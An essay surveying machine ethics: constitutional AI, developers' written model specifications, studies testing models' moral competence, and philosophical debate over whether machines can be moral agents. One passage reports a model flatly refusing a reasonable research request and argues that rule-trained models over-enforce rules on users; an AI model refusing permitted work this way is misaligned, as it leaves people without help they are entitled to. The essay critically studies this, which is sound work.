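A written text can include reasons as well as verdicts. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described constitutional AI, a method of training a model with such a text. The model answers a request, criticises its answer using a written principle and rewrites it, and the researchers train the model on the rewritten answers. The model then judges which of two answers better follows the principles, and these judgements supply the reward for reinforcement learning. The model produces most of the training examples, using principles that people write.

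Anthropic's first constitution was a list of principles from various sources. The philosopher Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, calls it eclectic and a bit silly. The company has since replaced it with a long document that explains the character and values it wants Claude to have. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating good judgement to imposing strict rules, and expects Claude to use its own ethical judgement in most situations. Anthropic also sets a few absolute prohibitions. It requires Claude to put not undermining human oversight of AI above its broader ethical views, because training may have given Claude mistaken values without anyone noticing.

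OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes how its models should behave in the Model Spec, first published in 2024. The company intended the document to guide the people who write and rate example answers, and it has also trained models to reason about written safety policies before they answer. Under the Model Spec's chain of command, OpenAI's rules outrank the instructions of businesses that build products with the model, and those outrank the user's. The model needs judgement to interpret the instructions, but in the 2025 version OpenAI tells it not to enforce morality on its own initiative.

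Suppose a care home instructs an AI assistant to report every dose a resident refuses. Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to follow reasonable instructions from a business, so the home would probably get its reports from either company's model. But when reporting seems wrong in a particular case and no higher rule covers it, Anthropic gives the model's own ethical judgement more weight than OpenAI does.

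Lazar prefers Anthropic's approach. An AI agent that can operate many kinds of software will encounter far more situations than anyone can write rules for, and every text is incomplete and needs interpretation, so he concludes that the model itself has to recognise what matters morally. He suspects that this explains why Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, worked so well from late 2025, but better programming skills could also explain it.

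He also describes an informal comparison of Claude and OpenAI's Codex. While preparing a study, he asked each for help finding people who had sought advice online about getting around unjust or absurd rules. Codex flatly refused. Claude was reluctant but explained why, and was more willing once he had answered its concerns. A single request doesn't prove much about either company's method, but it illustrates how a rule against helping with rule-breaking can block a reasonable request. In another paper, Lazar and his colleagues argue that training models to obey rules makes them enforce rules on their users too readily, even absurd or unjust ones.

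Written principles make a developer's intentions public, so outsiders can criticise them in a way they couldn't criticise 1.7 million separate verdicts. But training a model on a text doesn't ensure that the model follows it. Developers can gather evidence by examining the model's behaviour and, to some extent, its internal workings, but they don't have the kind of proof that is possible for a logic-based robot.

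### Performance and competence

Language models already do well when judged by how people rate their answers. In an interview with UAB Reporter (2026), the philosopher Joshua May cites studies in which many ordinary people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to a human's, and even to that of the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. May calls this moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs. Moral competence also requires that the outputs depend on the morally relevant considerations. One model might advise respecting a resident's refusal because she understands the risk, and another because "respect the patient's wishes" is a common phrase in its training text. Their advice would be the same, but we could rely on only the first model to change it if the resident were confused.

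May worked with researchers at Google DeepMind and at other universities on a roadmap for testing moral competence. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors published it in *Nature* in February 2026. They identify three difficulties.

The most obvious problem is imitation without reasoning. Language models have learned from much of the internet, including the standard moral dilemmas and what philosophers have written about them, so a good answer to a familiar dilemma may just reproduce that material. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) calls this the facsimile problem. The roadmap's remedy is to write new cases designed to expose a model that is guessing, such as one about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother.

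Testers should also ask the same question in several forms, to check whether a model's answer depends on the case or on how it is presented. In one study that the roadmap cites, models gave substantially different and sometimes opposite answers when they had to choose from a list than when they replied briefly in their own words. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could affect the responses. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements cannot be upheld.

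Another difficulty is that the answer to a moral question can depend on many considerations, while other details are irrelevant. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but lying to keep a surprise party secret usually isn't, and the day of the week makes no difference. The roadmap recommends test questions in which both relevant and irrelevant details can be swapped. In the care home, a tester could vary whether the resident understands the risk, how dangerous a missed dose is and what day of the week it is. A competent model's advice should depend on the first two details but not the third.

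Moral values also vary between cultures and between areas of life, so a single set of correct answers would not suit a model that people use all over the world. May and his co-authors suggest that an international initiative may be necessary to develop tests for particular cultures. Freire and colleagues see the problem as one with the models themselves, which can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of a stable one. Both problems could be real, but testing for the first requires people from many cultures, while asking one model repeated questions could reveal the second.

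May does not believe current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. He and his co-authors argue that competence would be the best evidence that a model will behave reliably on a large scale. This is plausible because no test can include every case, and a model that responds to the right considerations is more likely to handle untested cases well.

### Finding what matters in a case

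Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar point out in *Beyond Verdicts* that most tests still focus on whether a model's verdict matches a human one on a carefully prepared case. As with MedEthEx, preparing the case is part of the moral work. Someone has already removed irrelevant details, described an act as "stealing" and presented the situation as a dilemma. Kilov and colleagues designed two experiments to find out how much this preparation helps the models.

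In both experiments, models and people read 12 short cases. For each, they had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach an overall judgement and say what else they would want to know. Other people then compared pairs of anonymous answers and chose the better one on each of the five tasks. In the first experiment, 590 assessors judged answers to cases from published research. In the second, 586 assessors judged answers to new cases that mixed relevant features with irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words.

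The researchers analysed the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength β. If people's answers have a strength of 0, the probability that assessors prefer a system's answer to the human one is 1/(1 + e^−β). A strength of 0.33, the highest in the first experiment, corresponds to a probability of 58%. The table shows these probabilities for the first task, identifying the relevant features.

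| System | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference |
| OpenAI o1 | 56% | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

No model did significantly worse than people on any task with the published cases. With the new cases, three models did worse than people at finding the relevant features, and two of those, Claude and Gemini, also did worse at weighing them. The models did as well as people at giving reasons and drawing conclusions, and Gemini was better at identifying missing information.

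This supports the suspicion that prepared cases make the models look better than they are, but Kilov and colleagues overstate the overall pattern when they call it "a striking reversal". Half of the models were no worse than people on the new cases, and the differences were modest. The new cases contained distracting details, but the models were also less likely to have seen them in training, so either change could explain the drop. The comparison also used the best of several human answers for each case, but each model's first answer.

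The assessors may not have been good judges either. In the second experiment, professional philosophers also answered the cases, and the assessors did not rate them above other people on any task. Philosophers may be no better than others at everyday moral problems, or assessors without philosophical training may have been unable to recognise a better analysis. If the second explanation is right, their ratings of the models are less informative too.

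The models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. Lazar, who took part in the research, now believes that the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. He argues for this partly by inviting readers to give a model a moral problem and judge the response themselves, which tests the model's performance. Repeating the second experiment with newer models could show whether they also pick out the relevant features from a cluttered description.

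Other tests examine the reasoning more directly. *MoReBench* (Chiu, 2026) includes 150 examples that test whether models can reason within five major ethical theories. Neither the models' results on mathematics, programming and science tests nor the usual improvements that come with larger models predicted how well they reasoned morally. The models favoured some theories, including Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics of duty, whereas An and Du's untrained model had leaned towards virtue ethics. The two studies used different measures, and MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* warns that researchers reach different conclusions about models because their tests define moral competence differently.

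### From outputs to understanding

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs of what produces its answers. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models using moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for scenarios about one concern, such as care, and subtracted the average for scenarios about other things. The result is a direction in the space of possible activations that corresponds to care.

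The researchers checked these directions using Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. The models' activations separated the posts in line with those labels. When the researchers added a direction to a model's activations while it was answering moral questions, its answers shifted predictably. The directions were already present after the initial training on text, before any training in how to behave.

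This is good evidence that models have some internal organisation behind their moral language and don't only copy phrases. The last step matters most, because information can be present in a model without affecting what it does. But a model could use a representation of care to write a convincing cruel character as easily as to give kind advice. Freire and colleagues add that finding information in a model does not show that the model uses it robustly or appropriately. They also would not credit current models with "moral competence" in its strongest sense, if that requires concern for others and a capacity for responsibility. Whether competence in the weaker sense could amount to moral agency depends on what agency requires.

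### How far value alignment continues machine ethics

Much of this research is now called value alignment, the effort to make an AI system's behaviour conform to chosen human values or intentions. It continues machine ethics in that both require somebody to specify how a machine should behave. Vishwanath and colleagues included "value alignment" among the alternative terms in their search for work on machine ethics. The difficulty of choosing a moral theory remains, now as the question of whose values to use.

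But a machine can be aligned with somebody's intentions without reasoning morally. A developer could stop a care robot from revealing medical information by removing its internet connection or adding a filter that blocks messages containing patients' names. The robot would then behave as intended without representing privacy as a moral consideration, so it would be at most an implicit ethical agent in Moor's classification. Alignment in this sense also doesn't guarantee good conduct, because the intentions may be bad.

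Lazar defines an aligned agent as one that responds appropriately to the reasons that apply to it, which brings alignment closer to machine ethics. He rejects the view that developers can rely instead on external controls, such as filters and programs that monitor a model's reasoning, because those controls must also judge what is acceptable. This argument is strong for agents that do many kinds of work, but weaker for a filter with one narrow job, which may only have to recognise a patient's name. Lazar accepts that developers can simplify the moral problem by restricting what agents can do, but he thinks this would remove much of the agents' value and become harder as they grow more capable.

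He also distinguishes analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from practical competence, the disposition to act on them. The two are easy to confuse in moral tests. Most of his group's research concerns analytical competence, and he calls it a bet that progress there will lead to better conduct. He remarks that people who want to behave more ethically don't usually see a doctorate in moral philosophy as the most direct route. Kilov and colleagues likewise cite research in which models could discuss moral concepts but did not apply them consistently in their decisions. A language model might write an excellent analysis of why a resident's refusal deserves respect, but still report her to the nurse when it controls the robot at her bedside.

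## The argument that moral agency requires a mind

A language model can produce good moral advice, but many philosophers would deny that this makes it a moral agent, because they believe moral agency requires a mind and machines don't have one. Coeckelbergh (2009) calls the view of agency behind this argument the standard account. The argument has these steps:

1. A moral agent acts on intentional states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions.
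2. A moral agent understands moral reasons.
3. A moral agent can be a fitting target of praise or blame.
4. Only a being with a mind can meet these conditions.
5. No present machine has a mind.
6. Therefore, no present machine is a moral agent.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject at least one premise. Floridi and Sanders, for example, deny that a moral agent needs intentional states. Among those who accept the argument, some take "mind" to mean consciousness, some the ability to feel pleasure and pain, and others thoughts that have meaning for the thinker. The conclusion applies only to present machines. Extending it to all possible machines would require showing that none could have a mind.

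### Consciousness and free choice

The philosopher Kenneth Himma (2009) argues in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* that moral agency requires consciousness. He counts people and dogs as agents because they perform acts, whereas a tree that grows leaves does not. A moral agent must also be accountable for its behaviour under moral standards, which requires the capacity to choose freely and knowledge of right and wrong.

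To choose freely, an agent must at least be the direct cause of its own behaviour. If an attacker injects someone with a drug that causes uncontrollable anger, the victim does not choose what they do next. To know right from wrong, an agent must have moral concepts, grasp basic principles, and be able to notice which facts make a principle relevant and apply it in clear cases. For example, the agent must recognise that firing a loaded gun at somebody's head falls under the principle against harming people.

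Himma thinks that these conditions presuppose consciousness, although none of them mentions it and a language model's answers can at least appear to show moral knowledge. His main reason is that accountability involves praise and punishment, which are rational responses only to beings that can feel things such as pride and shame. It would therefore make no sense to censure a care robot that feels nothing.

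One objection is that this shows only that some ways of praising and blaming are pointless. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, agrees that we shouldn't praise an unconscious agent to make it happy, but she argues that it could still deserve praise if it helped a stranger because helping was right. We also blame dead people, who can no longer feel shame. Himma could reply that the dead could once feel it, so they were the kind of being that can be blamed. This answers the example, but not Semler's distinction between deserving praise and being able to enjoy it.

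Deborah Johnson, the author of the early computer ethics textbook, gives a different reason for denying that computers are moral agents. According to the theory of action that Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, adopts, behaviour is a morally assessable action if it meets five conditions:

- The agent has mental states, including an "intending to act".
- The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
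- The mental states cause this outward behaviour.
- The behaviour has an effect on the world.
- The effect is on a moral patient, whom it can help or harm.

Johnson accepts that computers can meet the last four conditions if internal states take the place of mental ones. For example, a computer's internal states might cause it to send a signal that turns off a life-support machine. But she denies that these states are mental, and adds that even if they were, the computer would have no intending to act. She illustrates this with John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about Mary. John shoots her and Jack does not, because only John forms the intending to act, and he forms it freely.

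Some computer systems are non-deterministic, which might seem to give them a similar freedom. Johnson replies that we cannot know whether their non-determinism resembles ours in the morally relevant way, which she admits is mysterious. This is a good reason not to treat unpredictability as proof of freedom, but it doesn't support her conclusion that computers "can never be" moral agents. If we cannot know that a machine has this freedom, we also cannot know that every future machine will lack it. Compatibilists, who think free will is possible even if earlier events determine everything we do, would also reject her account of freedom. Many require only that an action has the right kind of cause, such as a process that responds to reasons.

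Himma and Johnson both hold that a moral agent must act freely. Himma makes the possibility of artificial moral agents depend on whether machines can be conscious. Johnson bases her argument on freely intending to act rather than on consciousness, and she concludes that no future computer can be a moral agent. A conscious care robot that chose its own actions and knew right from wrong would meet Himma's conditions, but Johnson would still describe it as a product of human decisions that cannot be a moral agent by itself.

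### Whether a designed machine can have its own reasons

Johnson calls computers moral entities and does not think they are morally neutral, because designers direct them at certain results and users put them to work. She describes this directedness as a kind of intentionality that people build into the machine.

Johnson's simplest example is a landmine that kills a child many years after a war. Nobody meant to kill the child, but the designer made the mine explode under pressure and soldiers chose where to put it, so we would be wrong to treat the explosion as morally neutral, like a natural event. She applies the same analysis to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them and learns better methods as it goes. Its designer and user may no longer know exactly how it works, but she says this only means they took a risk. In each case the designer, the artefact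 and the user act together, and we should evaluate all three. She worries that calling the machine an independent agent would hide the human decisions behind it.

A person's reasons can be her own even if she learned the values behind them from somebody else. A nurse may respect patients' refusals because her mother taught her to, and this is still her own reason for leaving a resident alone. The fact that people gave a machine its purposes therefore isn't enough to show that it can't have reasons of its own.

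A better argument is that the nurse can question what she learned. In *Moral zombies*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz (2021) gives the example of algorithms that find customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by looking for poor people who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. She points out that these algorithms cannot wonder whether it is right to exploit vulnerable people, or decide to do more ethical work. This is true of the programs she describes, but the problem is that they cannot evaluate their goals. The objection would not apply to a machine that could, even though somebody had designed it.

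Language models are a harder case because they can criticise an instruction and refuse to follow it. A defender of the standard account would say that the refusal is one more trained response, and that the developer could train the model to comply instead. But an agent's present values can be its own even if someone could change them later. We would not say that a nurse has no values just because a skilled enough brainwasher could replace them.

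### Meaning, sampling and commitment

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, applies the standard account to language models. Keshet argues that only an agent capable of commitment can be morally responsible. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it and be able to regard its actions as its own. Keshet equates this kind of agency with the free will that responsibility requires, and denies that language models have it.

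The argument depends on a distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality. When a woman sees a dog and thinks "There is a dog in the yard", her thought is about the dog whether or not anyone interprets it, so its intentionality is intrinsic. A thermometer that shows 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. If there is no dog, the woman is mistaken, but a thermometer with a wrong reading is only malfunctioning. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer, because they learn how words relate to each other without access to what the words stand for.

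To produce text, a language model gives each possible next word, or part of a word, a probability and then usually draws one at random. Suppose a care home asks a model whether to tell the nurse about a refused tablet, and the model gives "report" a probability of 0.6 and "wait" a probability of 0.4. Over many runs, it would recommend reporting about 60% of the time. The draw makes the answer unpredictable, but Keshet argues that it doesn't make the model the author of a choice. He adds that a model may declare that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking them, without treating either statement as binding.

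Keshet is right that a random draw is not a choice. But if a model did choose, we should expect the choice to occur when the probabilities are calculated, before the draw. Suppose the model gave "report" a probability of 0.99 when the resident was confused and 0.01 when she understood the risk. The model would then be sensitive to a morally relevant fact, and its developer could remove the randomness by always selecting the most probable word.

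Keshet would answer that the earlier calculation also consists of statistical patterns, and that a model cannot recognise a reason *as* a reason. He says the same of "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. However, a statistical description of the mechanism doesn't settle whether the model can recognise reasons. A neuroscientist could describe a nurse's deliberation entirely as electrical and chemical activity, and the nurse would still have acted for a reason.

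His account of training is also incomplete. He states that models use sampling only after training, which is true when they are trained to predict the next word of existing texts, but not when they are trained by reinforcement learning. An and Du, for instance, trained their model on responses it had sampled itself. A model can therefore learn from the results of its own answers as well as from human writing, although this does not show that it is committed to those answers.

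Keshet's argument therefore depends on the claim that a model's internal states mean nothing *to the model*. If this means the model feels nothing, the argument is another version of the argument from consciousness. But it could also mean that the states are only about something when people interpret them. In that case, a robot that uses its camera to avoid bumping into a resident is a possible counterexample, since its representation of her position guides its movements whether or not anyone interprets it. Keshet replies to similar objections that having the right functions is not enough, because the states must also be significant for the system itself. He does not say how we could tell whether they are, except by pointing to features that present models lack.

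One such feature is a first-person perspective from which the model could own its actions. Some experiments suggest that models have a limited ability to report on themselves. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) describes research in which models trained to behave in a particular way could describe that tendency when asked. In another experiment, a researcher inserted the representation of a concept into a model's activations, and the model could sometimes report it, though very unreliably.

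Fenoglio argues that even perfect self-reports would not be commitments. Making a commitment requires a position in a social practice where others can challenge what one says and impose consequences. If a nurse promises to check on a resident and forgets, her colleagues can demand an explanation and stop relying on her word. Fenoglio concludes that no increase in a model's abilities could give it this position, but he leaves open whether future institutions could. If he is right, a machine may lack a social position rather than a mind, which would be a problem for the standard account as well as for people who attribute agency to language models.

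### Whether understanding harm requires feeling

Véliz bases her own argument on sentience, which she defines as the capacity to experience at least pleasure and pain. She adapts the philosophical zombie, an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human and behaves like one but has no experiences. A "moral zombie" would give to charity, keep promises and betray friends as we do, without feeling sympathy or guilt. Véliz argues that such a creature could not be a moral agent, and that algorithms resemble it in some of the tasks they perform.

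Véliz argues that nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without having felt pain, and that a being without this understanding cannot act for moral reasons. If you ask a moral zombie to stop standing on your foot because it hurts, the zombie will move, but she doubts that it is responding to your reason. A robot may offer to carry someone's heavy shopping because it is programmed to, but it does not know what aching arms feel like. She does not require experience of every kind of pain, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

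Véliz therefore rejects Moor's division between explicit and full ethical agents. She thinks that anything able to identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately would have to be sentient.

Semler replies that we can separate knowledge about pain from the feeling of it. An agent that had never felt pain could still know how pain affects people's behaviour, that they want it to stop and that causing it is bad. We rely on such knowledge when we judge it wrong to hurt an octopus, although we cannot imagine what an octopus feels. Our own experience can also be a poor guide to what others feel, since someone who has only felt ordinary sadness does not thereby understand depression.

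Semler also tests the claim against an account of understanding by the philosopher Alison Hills. On Hills's account, someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in their own words and draw the right conclusion about a similar case. A care robot might explain that a resident's refusal to take a tablet carries less weight if she has mistaken it for another one, and then apply the same reason to a resident who misheard the nurse. Semler sees nothing in these abilities that requires feeling.

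Véliz could point out that everyone in Semler's examples has felt *something*. We may not know what an octopus feels, but we know what pain is like for us, and that may be why the octopus's suffering matters to us. Semler accepts that no known being has moral understanding without any consciousness, so her claim that such a being is possible is partly speculative. But she argues that her opponents must explain why some experience of pain is necessary for understanding morality in general.

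Whether an agent must be able to feel in order to understand a wrong may depend on the wrong. Experience of pain seems highly relevant to understanding cruelty, but less relevant to understanding why a carer should not secretly read a resident's letters, which is wrong even if the resident never finds out and suffers no distress. Véliz's argument makes it plausible that an agent that cannot feel would miss something important about certain harms, but not that it would be unable to understand any moral reason.

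Véliz's second argument applies to privacy as much as to cruelty. Following David Hume, she holds that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act morally. A machine without feelings might list privacy among its values and give it a numerical weight, but on her view it would not *care* about privacy. Semler answers that a desire is a state that combines with beliefs to produce action, and need not involve feeling. A teacher can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. An unconscious agent could likewise want other people to be well. Whether such a state would count as caring is perhaps their central disagreement, and neither can settle it by pointing to how the machine behaves.

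Véliz also doubts that machines will ever fully match human moral behaviour, because rules can only approximate moral reasons. A programmer might tell a robot not to make people cry, but vaccinating a child is right even if the child cries. This problem is serious for systems with hand-written rules, but less serious for systems that learn from examples. It also concerns how people program machines rather than whether machines are conscious, as Semler notes of similar arguments.

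### What psychopaths show

Véliz claims only that sentience is necessary for moral agency, so a counterexample would have to be a moral agent that feels nothing. Psychopaths lack feelings such as guilt and remorse, and we often blame them for what they do, but they are sentient because they can feel pleasure and pain. If psychopaths are moral agents, they count against the stronger view that a moral agent needs guilt or sympathy.

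Véliz thinks that psychopaths are not full moral agents, and uses them to show that intelligence is not enough for moral agency. They can discuss moral arguments and report what other people think is wrong, but they have no moral convictions. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Being Amoral*, David Shoemaker similarly argues that psychopaths understand morality only as a set of rules, because they cannot identify with other people. Critics make a similar claim about machines.

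But it isn't clear that psychopaths' missing feelings prevent them from understanding morality. Neil Levy notes that philosophers dispute whether a lack of empathy interferes with learning moral concepts, and that there may be other ways to learn them. Semler adds that psychopaths have trouble governing their own behaviour, which might explain their failures equally well. They might also understand morality but not act on it, in which case they would be moral agents, but bad ones.

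Philosophers often compare psychopaths with autistic people, whom researchers have also described as having difficulty with empathy. *Fine Cuts of Moral Agency* cites much evidence that at least many autistic people understand morality and that others rightly hold them accountable. This might suggest that empathy is unnecessary for moral agency, but Semler describes a proposed distinction between recognising what others feel, which autistic people may find difficult, and sharing those feelings, which psychopaths mostly fail to do. If the distinction is accurate, the comparison is consistent with the view that shared feeling matters, but doesn't prove that view.

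*Are Psychopaths Responsible?* explains that psychopathy is also a matter of degree, with a conventional threshold for diagnosis. Moral agency may come in degrees too, so asking whether psychopaths as a group have it may be too simple. In any case, we can learn little about a being without emotions from evidence about people with unusual emotions.

### Present machines and possible machines

If "machine" means something mindless, then machines lack minds by definition, but we could not call a new device a machine until we knew it had no mind, and the definition would not help us find that out. If the word instead means something people manufacture, the claim that machines lack minds is empirical, so new evidence could disprove it, or a new machine could make it false.

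The authors who defend the standard account draw different conclusions about future machines:

| Author | What machines lack | Could a future machine be a moral agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Himma | Consciousness | Only if machines can be conscious |
| Johnson | Mental states, including a free intending to act | No |
| Véliz | Sentience | Perhaps, if it became sentient |
| Keshet | Intrinsic intentionality and ownership of actions | His argument covers only systems that predict and sample the next piece of text |

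Only Johnson rules out moral agency for every possible computer, and her argument does not justify so strong a conclusion. The case against present machines is stronger, though it is not a proof. Véliz admits she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, but she cannot prove it about rocks either, and she thinks that anyone who believes algorithms are sentient has to provide the evidence.

Evidence that a machine is sentient would be hard to find. Language models have learned from huge numbers of human descriptions of pain and joy, so a model could describe its suffering convincingly whether or not it suffered. A model's denial that it feels anything would be equally uninformative if its developer had trained it to deny having feelings. We would need to know what produces consciousness. Véliz suggests that it may require a living body, since a racing heart and sweating skin are part of how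 we feel fear. If so, better software alone could never make a computer sentient. Some future computer might be sentient, however, if the right organisation of information is enough to produce consciousness.

If Semler is right that moral agency does not require consciousness but being a moral patient does, engineers could one day build a machine that can do wrong but cannot be wronged. We could blame it for a resident's illness and switch it off without harming it.

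Behdadi and Munthe (2020) think the debate has become confused and of little practical use. They propose asking instead how far people should include artificial systems in practices that normally assume moral agency and responsibility. Véliz finds this kind of proposal unsatisfying, because if machines are not moral agents, somebody else has to take responsibility for what they do. She also warns that calling machines agents would let the people behind them escape blame. That risk is a good reason to use the word "agent" carefully, but it is not evidence about whether a machine has a mind.

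## The argument that moral agency depends on what a system does

Some philosophers reject the standard account and judge whether something is a moral agent by what it does. The best-known version of this view is in Floridi and Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They argue that a program can do good or evil without having free will, mental states or responsibility, and they call their subject "mind-less morality".

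Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, restates the argument and explains its motive. Environmental ethicists had widened the class of moral patients to include animals and ecosystems, but few people had reconsidered the class of moral agents, which still contained only humans and groups of humans, such as companies. Floridi wants it to include some artificial systems too.

### Levels of abstraction

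A level of abstraction is the set of features someone considers when observing a system. People can describe the same care home robot at different levels. An accountant might consider only its price, power consumption and repair bills. A nurse considers how it responds to residents and when it sends messages, and a programmer considers its code and stored data.

Floridi argues that we cannot usefully define some terms until we have chosen a level. Alan Turing avoided defining intelligence in 1950 by choosing typed conversation as his level and asking whether a machine could pass for a person there. Floridi and Sanders treat agency in the same way. At a given level, a system is an agent if it meets three conditions:

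- It is interactive, meaning that it responds to its surroundings and can act on them.
- It is autonomous, meaning that it can change its state without an outside stimulus.
- It is adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Floridi imagines watching various things through a video camera for 30 seconds. A pendulum is autonomous because it keeps moving without anyone pushing it, which is a much weaker sense of the word than when we call a patient's refusal autonomous. A postbox is interactive because it takes in letters. A person meets all three conditions, and a rock meets none. If an agent only had to affect its surroundings, an earthquake would be an agent.

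### The matchbox machine

Floridi's main example is Menace, a machine that plays noughts and crosses, which the AI researcher Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of 304 matchboxes, one for each position in which it may have to move. Each box contains coloured beads that stand for the possible moves, and the operator draws one at random.

Suppose a box contains one red, one green and one blue bead, so each move has a probability of 1/3. The operator draws green. If Menace wins the game, the operator puts the green bead back and adds three more, which raises the probability of choosing green next time to 4/6. After a tie the operator puts it back and adds one more, which raises the probability to 2/4. After a loss the operator removes the green bead, so Menace can't make that move from that position again. After enough games, Menace stops losing.

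Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent and choose moves that nothing on the board determines. At this level it is interactive and autonomous, but the observer cannot tell whether it learns. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve, so at this level it is also adaptable and therefore an agent. But someone who can look into the boxes and read the operator's manual sees that the contents of the boxes change while the rule for adding and removing beads stays fixed, so at this level Menace is not adaptable and not an agent.

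### Good and evil actions

In Floridi's restatement of his and Sanders's criterion, an action is open to moral assessment if it can cause moral good or evil, and an agent is a moral agent if it can perform such actions.

Floridi illustrates the argument with two agents, H and W, in a hospital. Both monitor a patient, adjust the room temperature and revise their procedures when treatments succeed or fail. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human and the other is a program, but an observer cannot tell which is which. Floridi concludes that if we count the human as a moral agent, we must count the program as one too.

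This conclusion follows only if the chosen level includes everything that matters. A defender of the standard account would say that it leaves out the most important difference, which is that one of the two understands what it is doing. Floridi replies that we cannot observe intentions directly, and that they become relevant only when we ask about responsibility. But we routinely infer people's intentions from evidence, for example when we distinguish a murder from an accident. We should be careful about attributing intentions because they are hard to observe, but this difficulty doesn't show that moral agents can do without them.

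The definition also leaves open what counts as moral evil. In his 2013 book, Floridi describes it as an increase in "metaphysical entropy", meaning the destruction or impoverishment of anything that exists, including data, though he doesn't think erasing a file is a moral crime in itself. A reader who finds this theory of value implausible could keep the definition of a moral agent and combine it with a more ordinary account of harm.

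Floridi and Sanders propose judging agents by a threshold on the features observable at the chosen level. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and morally evil if any of them violates it. They consider this test especially informative for software, whose observable features are numbers.

For the care robot, the number might be the minutes between a resident's refusal of a critical medicine and the robot's report to the nurse, with a threshold of 60. A robot that reported three refusals after 20, 45 and 58 minutes would be morally good. If it reported a fourth after 61 minutes, it would be morally evil, even if the resident came to no harm. This is very strict, and few of us would call a nurse evil for being a minute late once. Floridi's later wording, that an agent is evil "insofar as" its actions violate the threshold, is milder because it allows for degrees.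 In either version, somebody has to choose the threshold, which is a moral judgement that the test does not supply.

### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi thinks the only strong objection is that a machine cannot be responsible for what it does. He accepts that praising or blaming a machine would be ridiculous, but denies that this prevents it from being a moral agent.

This answer relies on the distinction he and Sanders draw between accountability and moral responsibility. An agent is accountable if it is the source of a good or bad action. He and Sanders write, in a passage that Tolmeijer and colleagues quote, that an agent must also have the right intentional states to be morally responsible. A robot without such states can therefore be accountable but not morally responsible.

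Engineers remain responsible for how they design a machine even when the machine is accountable, in this sense, for a particular action. Floridi compares them to the parents of a serial killer in his thirties. People may blame the parents bitterly for how they raised him, but the parents will not go to prison for his murders.

The comparison is imperfect because the son is responsible as well as accountable. If we blame the parents less than we otherwise would, it is partly because we can blame him. In the robot's case, there is no one like the son to blame.

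Floridi and Sanders also apply their account to animals and organisations. A dog can do good by finding a lost child, and we can train it to do this more reliably without deciding whether it has a concept of duty. The most attractive feature of their account is that it lets us assess and correct harmful behaviour before anyone has settled what kind of mind, if any, produced it.

### The care robot at two levels

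Suppose a care home's robot learns how long to wait before reporting that a resident has refused a tablet. The wait starts at 240 minutes. The robot shortens it by a tenth whenever the nurse marks a report as too late, and lengthens it by a tenth whenever she marks one as unnecessary. After two late reports, the wait has fallen to about 194 minutes. The nurse sees only that the robot now tells her sooner, while the programmer can see the rule and the stored number.

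| | Nurse's level | Programmer's level |
|---|---|---|
| Observable features | Refusals, messages, and changes in the robot's habits over several weeks | The same features, plus the code and the stored waiting time |
| Interactive? | Yes, it responds to refusals | Yes |
| Autonomous? | Yes, it sends a message hours later without a new prompt | Yes, its internal clock changes its state |
| Adaptable? | Yes, it learns to report sooner | No, a fixed rule changes a stored number |
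| Verdict | An agent, and a moral agent because a late report can do harm | Not an agent, and so not a moral agent |

Accountability depends on whether the robot counts as a moral agent. If a resident falls ill because the robot waited too long, the nurse and the programmer may agree about everything that happened and still disagree about what is accountable. At the nurse's level, the robot is a moral agent and the source of the failure, but at the programmer's level the machine contains no agent to hold accountable, only a rule that the programmer wrote.

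### Can people choose a level to get the answer they want?

It seems that people could choose whether the robot is a moral agent, by describing it at the nurse's level if they want it to be one and at the programmer's level if they don't. Floridi observes that buyers of commercial software usually can't read the code, whereas users of open-source software can. A company could therefore make its robot an agent from the customer's point of view by keeping the code secret.

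Some of Floridi's own examples make this worry more serious. He imagines a thermostat that changes colour in response to its surroundings. If the observer's level of abstraction includes the colour but not the surroundings, the thermostat appears to change without a stimulus and so counts as autonomous. It meets one of the conditions simply because the observer lacks information.

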